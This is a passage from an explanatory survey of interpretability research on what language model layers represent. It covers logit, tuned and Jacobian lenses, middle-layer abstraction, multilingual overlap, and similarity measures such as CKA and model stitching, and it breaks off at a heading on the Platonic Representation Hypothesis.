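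The improvement does not extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) found that, on image positions in multimodal models, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in three others.

Later layers do not always make a prediction more accurate. When a prompt contained incorrect worked examples, Belrose and colleagues found that for most models and tasks an intermediate layer gave more accurate answers than the last one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for sequences from a random process with known probabilities. In six models, tuned-lens readings from early to middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the final output was, perhaps because later layers shift the prediction towards patterns from pretraining. "Refinement" therefore means getting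 closer to the model's final output, which may be wrong.

### What a trained translator can hide

The logit lens tests whether intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the output. The tuned lens cannot test this, because if a layer rotated all its vectors, the matrix A could rotate them back. The readings would then look smooth even though the network had changed its coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues have a partial reply. A translator trained on one layer usually performs only modestly worse on neighbouring layers, so the coordinates seem to change gradually, and the ablations suggest that the lens detects information the model uses. These results support the claim that an affine map can predict the output from an early layer, but they do not show that the layer itself represents a prediction, since a good translator could also compute the likely output from other information.

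*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens can obscure intermediate steps. The paper compares the logit lens and the tuned lens with a new Jacobian lens, which scores tokens by an activation's average effect on present and future outputs. In one prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked lower, if it appeared at all. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that the tuned lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, and may obscure the steps by which it gets there.

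In layers 0 to 33 of the same model, the translator's matrix was close to the identity. Once Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset b, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens, so the matrix was not applying a rotation in these layers. But the tuned lens's whole advantage came from b, which is the same for every prompt, so that advantage is not evidence that these layers hold a draft prediction.

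*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations, contain the answer in a rotated form that a tuned lens could decode. In the best case, the share of relevant tokens rose only from 3.4% to 5.3%. The paper treats this as a particularly strong negative result because the lens's translator could only rescale coordinates. That restriction seems to weaken the result instead, since rescaling coordinates cannot undo a rotation.

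### Lenses on recurrent networks

If the running prediction comes from residual connections, it should also appear in networks that have these connections but lack attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested this in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* by training tuned lenses for three Mamba models and one RWKV model. Both architectures are recurrent and carry a fixed-size state from token to token. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. This is good evidence that the pattern does not require attention.

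In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly showed the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which means that an almost unchanged input vector decodes to its own token. A shared matrix can't be enough on its own, though, because GPT-2 also has one and its early layers rarely decode to the input token.

Huginn-3.5B is recurrent in a different sense, as it passes each token's vector through the same four layers repeatedly. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and ran the loop 16 times, for a total of 68 layers. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which first applies the two layers that normally follow the loop.

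Neither lens showed smooth refinement from layer to layer. The rank of the model's eventual answer swung widely with each pass through the loop. At the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. At the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output has to suit both the next pass and the layers after the loop.

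Readings from the same layer on successive passes were more orderly. On 67 sums that Huginn solved, the rank of the answer improved quickly over the first few passes. The intermediate result improved at the same time rather than earlier, so there was little sign that the model calculated in steps. Huginn may therefore refine a prediction from one pass to the next, but this can only be seen by comparing layers that use the same format. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which also studies looped transformers, notes that even a clear reading does not show that later computation uses the value.

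### Guess, then refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to read the predictions at each layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. By the last layer, another token had replaced about 80% of these early predictions, so most were replaced rather than refined. When the first layer's top prediction was a rare token, it was almost always replaced.

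The roles of earlier and later layers were easier to distinguish on questions with a fixed set of answers. On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and later layers selected one of them. Sentiment questions followed the same pattern with "positive" and "negative". For one such question, the top tokens in Llama 3 8B were punctuation and line breaks for much of the first half. "Love" and "neutral" joined the top tokens at layers 17 and 18, and "positive" ranked first from layer 19 on.

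Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases with an intervention that did not rely on the lens. They copied the activation at the answer position of a sentiment question into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. The change occurred near the depth where the lens showed the options in the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the transition too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top tokens.

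For correct three-token factual answers, such as "New York City", Pythia's first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 of 32, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Single-token answers took about 15 layers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is hard because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. The later tokens are also easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as when "City" follows "New York". When the models gave wrong answers, the first token still generally took the most layers, but multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones.

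Predictability may also explain why articles and prepositions reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs reached it closer to layer 20. If the lens's earliest predictions are frequent tokens, these tokens can rank first without refinement.

### A draft or a default?

A frequent token is a sensible guess for a model that knows little about the context. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that one direction of the unembedding matrix encodes how often each token occurs. Splitting the final vector into a part along this direction and a remainder gives

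p(v | context) ∝ f(v)^λ · g(v),

where f(v) is the token's frequency in the training text and g(v) is the contribution of the context. The exponent λ falls as a coherent passage goes on, stays high if the tokens are shuffled, and jumps back up where one article breaks off and another begins. So models do fall back on frequency when the context tells them little. An early layer has gathered little context, and by analogy its frequent-token reading could be a real draft. But Liu and colleagues measured λ at the output, not at early layers.

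The lens can also produce such readings when the layer holds no information about the next token. If an activation contained nothing usable about that token, the tuned lens would do best by giving the same distribution q for every prompt. The average KL divergence is smallest when q equals the average of the model's final output distributions, in which frequent tokens have the highest probabilities. A layer with no draft prediction would therefore appear to guess "the". Models can also store token frequencies outside the layers. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that offsets in the output step of BERT and GPT-2 adjust predictions for word frequency. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) builds the frequencies into that step before training begins.

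Gupta and colleagues checked for such an artefact in three ways. First, they point out that frequent tokens dominate only in early layers, although the lens has the same training objective at every layer. Second, they found that the lens's average probability for each token matched the final output's average. A constant default would give both results, so neither check separates the two explanations. In the third, more informative check, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top reading in early layers. A lens that supplied the frequencies by itself should have predicted "the" much less often. The logit lens, which has no trained part, gives some evidence for an artefact because it mostly showed rare tokens in the same layers, though Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its failure to decode those layers.

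A draft prediction can be told from a default because only the draft should depend on the prompt. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours a default in roughly the first third of the network, at least for what the tuned lens adds. The copied activations in Pythia favour something closer to a draft once the answer options are in place. Training a lens that learns only an offset for each layer, on the models Gupta and colleagues studied, would show directly how much of those models' early readings depends on the prompt.

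### What a sequence of readings retains

Even when the readings depend on the prompt, they can reflect more than the developing answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They recorded the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, then trained linear probes to recover properties of the object from these scores alone. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL 8B.

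| What the probe received | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 33% | 50% |
| Full activation at the best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% |
| "Yes" and "no" scores at every layer | 62% | 93% | 81% |
| Final "yes" and "no" scores only | 14% | 37% | 56% |
| As many final scores as in the third row, for other tokens too | 85% | 98% | 81% |

The third row contains far more numbers than the fourth, which explains some of the difference. The last row removes this advantage and does at least as well, so the final output also carries many details that the answer doesn't need. A probe could even estimate the number of background objects from the "yes" and "no" scores across all layers, with an average error of 1.1, compared with 1.8 from the final layer's two scores and 2.0 by guessing.

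A token's score at a layer is a projection of the activation, so other concepts can affect it. A change in the score for "yes" from one layer to the next may therefore reflect the size of the sphere or the clutter around it rather than growing evidence that the sphere is there.

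## The view that the most abstract layers lie in the middle

According to the third view, the layers go from the form of the input to abstract content and then back to the form of the output. The input and output of a language model both depend on exact wording, so if the model also represents what a text is about regardless of wording, the middle layers are the obvious place for it to do so. This view would explain why probes on Gemma 7B perform best on facts and reasoning tasks between half and two thirds of the depth, and less well in the last layers. It would also mean that the running prediction is present only in the later part of the network.

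### Text embeddings from every layer

A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, which search engines and classifiers use to compare texts by meaning. Developers usually take it from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings from every layer on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models were BERT, the next-token transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and the recurrent model Mamba.

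On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores slightly overstates the improvement, because some layer would score highest by chance even if all were equally good. But chance would not explain why the best layer was often near the middle.

Results from image networks suggest that the training objective affects where the most abstract layers lie. Skean and colleagues found that in four vision transformers, probes for the object in the picture kept improving up to the last layers. In a fifth, AIM, which learns to predict the next image patch, the probes worked best in the middle layers. Presumably, a network that has to output concrete detail can't keep its most abstract representations in its last layers. This explanation is incomplete,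 though, because two of the other four, BEiT and MAE, also learn by reconstructing hidden patches.

### Why next-token models seem to compress in the middle

To explain the advantage of middle layers, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the token vectors within a prompt spread out at each layer. Let Z be a matrix with one row for each token's activation. The matrix K = ZZᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. Dividing each eigenvalue of K by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one, and the matrix-based entropy in its most common form is

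S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If four vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, every share is ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits. If the four vectors are identical, one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. Low entropy therefore means a few directions account for nearly all of the activations.

In Pythia, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The dip was deeper in larger models and grew during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues attribute the difference to the context available to each model. BERT uses the words on both sides of each position, so it can keep most of the detail, while a next-token model uses only earlier words and filters out detail that does not help it predict. This explanation does not easily account for Mamba, which also predicts the next token but had a much flatter curve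 than Pythia.

A later paper, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Layer by Layer*, found a more mundane cause. Within the first few layers of a language model, the vector at the first token of the text typically grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In the example of four vectors at right angles, making one of them 100 times longer lowers the entropy from 2 bits to about 0.004, although the other three are as distinct as before.

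They also proved that such growth forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue of K equals the largest sum of squared projections that any single direction can collect. The direction of the first token alone collects M + cR, out of a total of M + R, so

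p₁ ≥ (M + cR) / (M + R).

When M is far larger than R, this share is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0, whatever the other tokens contain.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B from adding anything to the first token, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The same intervention removed the model's attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token. Copying from that token contributes almost nothing, so a head that attends mostly to it has almost no effect. Mamba has no attention heads and so no need for a sink, which may be why its curve is flatter.

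The dip in entropy is therefore largely due to one uninformative token, so it is poor evidence that the other tokens have become more abstract. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still divide the network into three phases: mixing information between tokens up to about 20% of the depth, compressed processing up to 85%, and refinement of the output after that.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension, which avoids this problem because they compared the last tokens of many different texts. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. In a uniform cloud of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows as r to the power d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going about 2^(1/d) times as far, which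 is 2 times on a line and 1.41 times on a plane. The ratio of the two distances therefore gives an estimate of d.

In four of the five 32-layer models tested, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words of the texts kept the dimension low at every layer, and untrained models had no peak. Texts that were close neighbours at the peak were often far apart at the input. Around the same depth, linear probes first became able to classify sentiment and toxicity from the activations. This is better evidence of abstraction than the entropy dip. It also suggests the opposite geometry, since activations spread out across texts in layers where entropy suggests compression within a text.

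### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the output with the intact model's on text from a large public corpus. The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

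Deleting or moving the first layer, however, ruined the predictions of every model. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia but did much less damage in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on these results and several other measurements.

| Stage | Place | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention favours the previous five tokens |
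| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Build features from the context | Probes improve quickly, while the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens multiply and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

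"Ensembling" means that many components contribute to the prediction of the next token. One test used probes trained to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". A probe on several token-promoting neurons did better than any probe on a single one, and sometimes better than the model itself.

The stages match the third view quite well, since the first converts the input, the last two prepare the output, and the features in between become more abstract. But deleting layers does not show that the middle is abstract, because a network whose layers all made small corrections to a running prediction would also survive losing one. The claim that the second stage makes little progress towards a prediction depends on the logit lens, which often fails to decode early layers. Lad and colleagues also say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at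 once.

### Different languages in the middle layers

Translation gives a more direct test, because it changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. If the middle layers represent meaning, the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar there.

Several studies found this pattern. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) passed translated sentences through Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B and counted how many nearest neighbours each sentence shared with its translation. The overlap between English and other languages peaked in the middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) looked for the neurons in BLOOM-560M that respond most specifically to a concept in each language. The sets for different languages overlapped most in layers 10 to 17 of 24 and less in the last layers. The first layers also had many concept-specific neurons, probably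 because neurons there respond to particular word pieces, but these concept-specific neurons differed between languages.

A model might learn this from texts that appear alongside their translations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) tested the idea by training Finnish–English models with and without such texts. In all of them, the share of neurons that responded similarly to both languages peaked in layers 14 and 15, at close to 60%. The models evidently don't need translations to develop shared representations in their middle layers.

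*When Meanings Meet* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an intervention. It averaged a concept's activations over several languages and inserted the average into a prompt that asked for the translation of a different concept. If the model then translates the inserted concept, the languages must share enough of the concept's representation for the average to work. The study applied this test to checkpoints from throughout training and found that shared concept spaces form early.

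However, sharing representations does not make the middle layers neutral between languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) examined how training on an additional language changes a model's representation of English concepts. Even after the study aligned the models separately at each of their 12 layers, the positions of the English concepts differed most in the middle layers. If two languages use the same representation, learning one can change how the model represents concepts in the other.

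### The Jacobian lens

The most detailed evidence for the view that the middle layers are the most abstract comes from Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It mainly uses the Jacobian lens (J-lens) mentioned above, which measures average effects on present and future outputs.

Let h(l, t) be the residual stream after layer l at position t, and h(final, t′) the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed the matrix

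J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t),

over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resembled training text. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix before it applies the model's own output step:

JLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(J(l) h(l)).

The J-lens reduces to the logit lens when J(l) is the identity matrix. Like the tuned lens, it allows for a change of coordinates between layers, but its matrix is not trained to match the model's output.

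For example, suppose activations have two numbers, the score for "red" is the first number, and the later layers add three times the second number to the first. The activation (0, 1) then produces a score of 3 for "red". The logit lens uses only the first number and gives 0, while the J-lens gives 3. If the later layers did this in only half of all contexts, the average derivative would be 1.5, so the J-lens would give 1.5 in every context, including those where the model was not going to say "red". A high J-lens score means that the activation tends to bring up a word across contexts, not that the word is predicted to come next.

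Experiments that change activations suggest that this distinction is real. *MicroLens* (2026) replaced one entity, such as a country, with another by changing the activation at the entity's own position along the lens directions for the two names. At layers 20 and 21, J-lens directions made the model give the new entity's answer for 73% of pairs on one fact-lookup task and 45% on another, while logit-lens directions did so for only 2% and 16%. At the last token, where the model is about to answer, the logit-lens direction worked better. Pushing the activation towards another country's capital succeeded for 90% of items from layer 7 with the logit-lens direction, but only from layer 28 with the J-lens direction.

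### A band of abstract content

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. They applied the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly", which the model wrote as several tokens. The readings at earlier layers included "arithmetic" and "math". Deeper layers gave "nine" and then "seven", and the final layers gave "edly", the next token to copy. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

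Measurements over many texts showed a similar pattern. In about the first third of the network, the readings were mostly noise, and no tokens stood out. In a long middle band, a few tokens stood out, and the same concept often ranked highest from one position to the next. In the last few layers, this persistence disappeared and the readings increasingly matched the model's next token. Comparing the J-lens directions of different layers with CKA also showed three blocks of layers, divided at about these depths.

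The middle band runs from about layer 38 to layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so these numbers are percentages of depth, as are the layer numbers given earlier for the tuned lens on this model. The measured layers are about four percentage points apart, so the edges of the band are approximate.

The band is much wider than "the middle" might suggest, and it extends into layers that Lad and colleagues assign to preparing the output. Its contents also change with depth. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 became the top reading at around layer 71. The next result, 42, did so about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The same part of the network can therefore both represent abstract content and make progress towards an answer.

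The readings also sometimes depended on language. When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", the readings from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing these two English words with "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long". The shared representation in this model seems closer to English than to a neutral format.

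### Blended country names

All the measurements of the band depend on the J-lens, so the empty first third could be a failure of the instrument. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and tested it with an experiment that does not need the lens. They took 16 pairs of country names and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of a country's embedding, they gave the model a blend,

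(1 − a) e(B) + a e(A),

where e(A) and e(B) are the embeddings of the two countries and a rises from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting activation lay along the line from the pure B activation to the pure A activation:

share = (h(a) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers it rose smoothly with a, so a 30% blend gave an activation about 30% of the way along the line. From around layer 38, it stayed near 0 until a reached some threshold, which varied from trial to trial, and then jumped to nearly 1. At about the same depth, one of the two countries began to rank highly in the J-lens even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible.

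This is good evidence that something in the model changes at about the depth where the readings become meaningful, but it doesn't show that earlier layers lack abstract content. A model never receives an even blend of two countries in normal use, and early layers could represent an ordinary country name well while passing on a blend unchanged.

### How much of the activation is abstract

Gurnee and colleagues also estimated how many J-lens directions are active at once. They rebuilt each activation as a sum of a few such directions with positive weights, adding directions until another one helped no more than a random direction would. The estimate was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the middle band. These directions never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

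Several related words can express one concept, so 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readings at any comma included only about six of the words it had read, even across all layers in the band. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the readings after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. The readings apparently reflected the category rather than a memory of each word.

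The remaining 90% or more of the variance includes grammar and other information that the model uses without putting it into words, and perhaps concepts that no single token expresses. The J-lens study therefore supports the claim that the middle layers contain abstract content, but not the claim that their activations are abstract as a whole.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic studied its own closed models and invited Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda reports that he reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The layers again formed blocks, but less clearly, and the middle looked more like two or three overlapping bands than one. The multilingual experiments worked, but those on arithmetic and planning rhymes did not, perhaps because the model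 was weaker or the replication contained mistakes.

Nanda also suggests that the English readings in Chinese text may appear simply because English tokens have longer vectors in the unembedding matrix, which would place them at the top of a ranking more often. According to the review, most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

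Results on smaller models are mixed. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked correct answers worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers it compared. It computed the matrices from only 30 sequences, then 150, but the small samples may not explain the failure, since Nanda notes that even ten prompts gave good results in Anthropic's tests. Measuring the rank of the final answer also favours the logit lens, which reads activations in the output's coordinates.

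In *J-space, open models*, Elie found three blocks in Qwen3 1.7B and tested whether the middle layers influence the output for longer than other layers do. In texts of 128 tokens, a small change to a middle layer had 56% as much effect 96 tokens later as 12 tokens later. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure was 26%, and the effects of changes to early layers faded more slowly. This counts against the idea that the middle layers are especially good at holding information over time. But Elie is not an expert in the field, let an AI model run the experiments almost unaided, and warns that their design may not make sense to a specialist.

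### Wording still matters in the middle

If the middle layers were abstract as a whole, two sentences with the same meaning should be closer there than two sentences that merely share words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of three sentences in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. For example, a group could be "A black dog sits beside a white cat", the paraphrase "A white cat has a black dog next to it", and the distractor "A white dog sits beside a black cat". A layer passes if the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third.

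They applied this test to Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. When they averaged the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. When they used only the last token, it tended to stop improving in the middle layers. The embedding models passed almost every time when the distractor named a different entity, but did much worse when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

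Rizwan and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. Accuracy was highest in the first layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before falling again near the output. So shared wording distorted the comparisons most in the layers where individual words were hardest to identify. This is possible because a probe has to recover one exact token from one position, while the distance between sentences depends on everything in their activations. Two sentences with the same words can therefore stay close together even if no linear probe can identify the words.

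The study's results also differ from those of Skean and colleagues on which layers give the best embeddings. On the same benchmark, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, fell at about 40 to 60% of the network's depth, and recovered in later layers. Ranking scores stayed almost flat, and clustering mostly improved with depth. The highest scores were usually in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Both studies give reason not to use the final layer by default, but their results conflict on whether the middle layers are better. The studies tested mostly different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

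The oversized first token could also contribute. If an average over a sentence includes that token, the token will dominate the average and make all sentences look alike. This would hurt averages more than last-token vectors, which is the pattern Rizwan and colleagues observed. It can't be the whole explanation, because they found a similar dip in an embedding model that uses full attention and whose entropy stayed roughly constant across layers.

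Their results conflict with a strong version of the third view, in which the network represents meaning instead of wording by its middle layers. They are compatible with the J-lens results, because content that makes up less than a tenth of the variance can strongly affect the output while barely changing the distance between two activations. A comparison of whole middle-layer activations may therefore mostly reflect grammar and wording, even when a few directions in those activations represent the meaning.

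## The view that different networks share their middle layers

The fourth view extends the third from one network to many. If early layers depend on the form of the input and late layers on the form of the output, two networks with different inputs and outputs should be most alike in their middle layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect this similarity. Photographs of beaches and sentences about beaches come from the same world, so networks that become good enough at modelling either should arrive at similar representations of that world. If so, architecture and training data affect a network's representations less as the network improves.

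Networks can be alike in three ways, which people often confuse. Two layers have the same content if a probe can read the same concepts from both. They have the same geometry if they also place the same inputs close together and far apart. Two networks have the same order of processing if they form their concepts in the same sequence. Layers with the same content can have different geometries, and networks that end with the same geometry can form their concepts in different orders. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, give the example of one network that sorts objects by shape and then by colour, and another that does the reverse.

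### Three measures of similarity

Researchers compare layers from different networks by looking at how each layer arranges the same inputs, or by testing whether one network can use the other's activations. Comparing activations number by number would not be meaningful, because layers may have different widths, and even in identical architectures, the same neuron takes on different roles when training starts from different random weights.

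Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares arrangements. Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in a layer's activation, and let Y be the table for the other layer and the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, this amounts to comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between every pair of inputs. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

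Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by one constant, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction more than another changes it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated numbers that vary equally, and a second layer has the same two numbers with one of them multiplied by 10. The CKA between them is 0.71, even though the layers contain the same information, since a linear map recovers either one exactly from the other.

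Kornblith and colleagues chose not to ignore every linear change, because a measure that did would give every pair of layers the same score when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. In that case, a linear map can generally turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other.

The second measure, mutual nearest neighbours, depends only on which inputs are closest to each input. For each input i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in one layer and B(i) its k nearest neighbours in the other. The score is the average of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k over all inputs. In the invented example below, k is 2 and each activation is a single number, so each layer's activations lie on a line.

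| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| horse | 3 | 3 | dog, cat | bicycle, dog | ½ |
| bicycle | 8 | 4 | car, bus | horse, car | ½ |
| car | 10 | 6 | bus, bicycle | bus, bicycle | 1 |
| bus | 11 | 7 | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 1 |

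The score is 5/6, or 0.83, while neighbours picked at random would score 0.4 on average. In one dimension, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.95 here. CKA is higher because it depends mostly on the large distances between animals and vehicles, so the horse's move next to the bicycle hardly changes it.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers run an input through the first layers of network f, apply an affine map, and pass the result to the remaining layers of network g. They train only the map. If the combined network performs well, f's activations contain the information that g's remaining layers need, in a form that an affine map can extract. This doesn't establish that the two networks' activations have the same geometry, because the map can rotate and stretch them, just as the tuned lens can.

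### What these measures found in image networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their seed, which sets the random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. When they measured similarity with linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. With measures based on canonical correlation, which ignore more kinds of linear change, the figure was about 15% at best. In transformers, however, all the measures matched corresponding layers more often than chance.

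This test shows that corresponding layers are more alike than other pairs, but they may still not be very alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that what two such networks shared lay mostly in the few directions along which activations varied most. In the 64-unit second-to-last layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes the networks had learned to tell apart.

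These early results also place the similarity nearer the input than the middle. Networks trained on two different sets of small photographs had similar early layers but not similar later ones. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 stitching experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which early layers were also more interchangeable than later ones. They also report that *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) found a close match between networks trained with labels and those trained without.

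Layers that are similar within one network may not be similar across networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths. Using CKA, they found a "block structure" in the large ones, a long run of nearly identical consecutive layers, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Across networks trained with different seeds, the layers inside the blocks were highly dissimilar, while layers outside the blocks resembled each other.

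In the block, one direction accounted for most of the variation between images, and the layers passed it on almost unchanged. Removing this direction nearly eliminated the block. Nguyen and Raghu (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of images that shared simple visual statistics. The images in this group varied with the random seed.

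A small calculation shows how a few images can have this effect. If a layer places five of six items at 0 and the sixth at 100, its CKA is 1 with any layer that singles out the same item, but only 0.04 with a layer that singles out a different one. The oversized first token in language models distorts entropy similarly. Nguyen and colleagues also found that narrower networks developed blocks when trained on less data, so the blocks seem to appear when a network is large relative to its data.

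The pattern of layers differs between some architectures. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare layers and found that ResNets had distinct stages, while the early and late layers of vision transformers were much more alike. The first half of a ResNet resembled roughly the first quarter of a transformer, and the second half resembled the next third. The transformer's last layers were less similar to any part of the ResNet. Layers at the same relative depth therefore matched poorly across these architectures, although Csordás and colleagues found that they did match between language models.

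Some of the difference arises because attention can reach distant patches even in early layers, since the attention heads that attended only to nearby patches were the most similar to early ResNet layers. Residual connections explain more of it. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer without them in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it. The layers of a transformer are therefore alike at least partly because each one leaves much of the running total in place. This is evidence against a single pattern of early, middle and late layers that every network shares.

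### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

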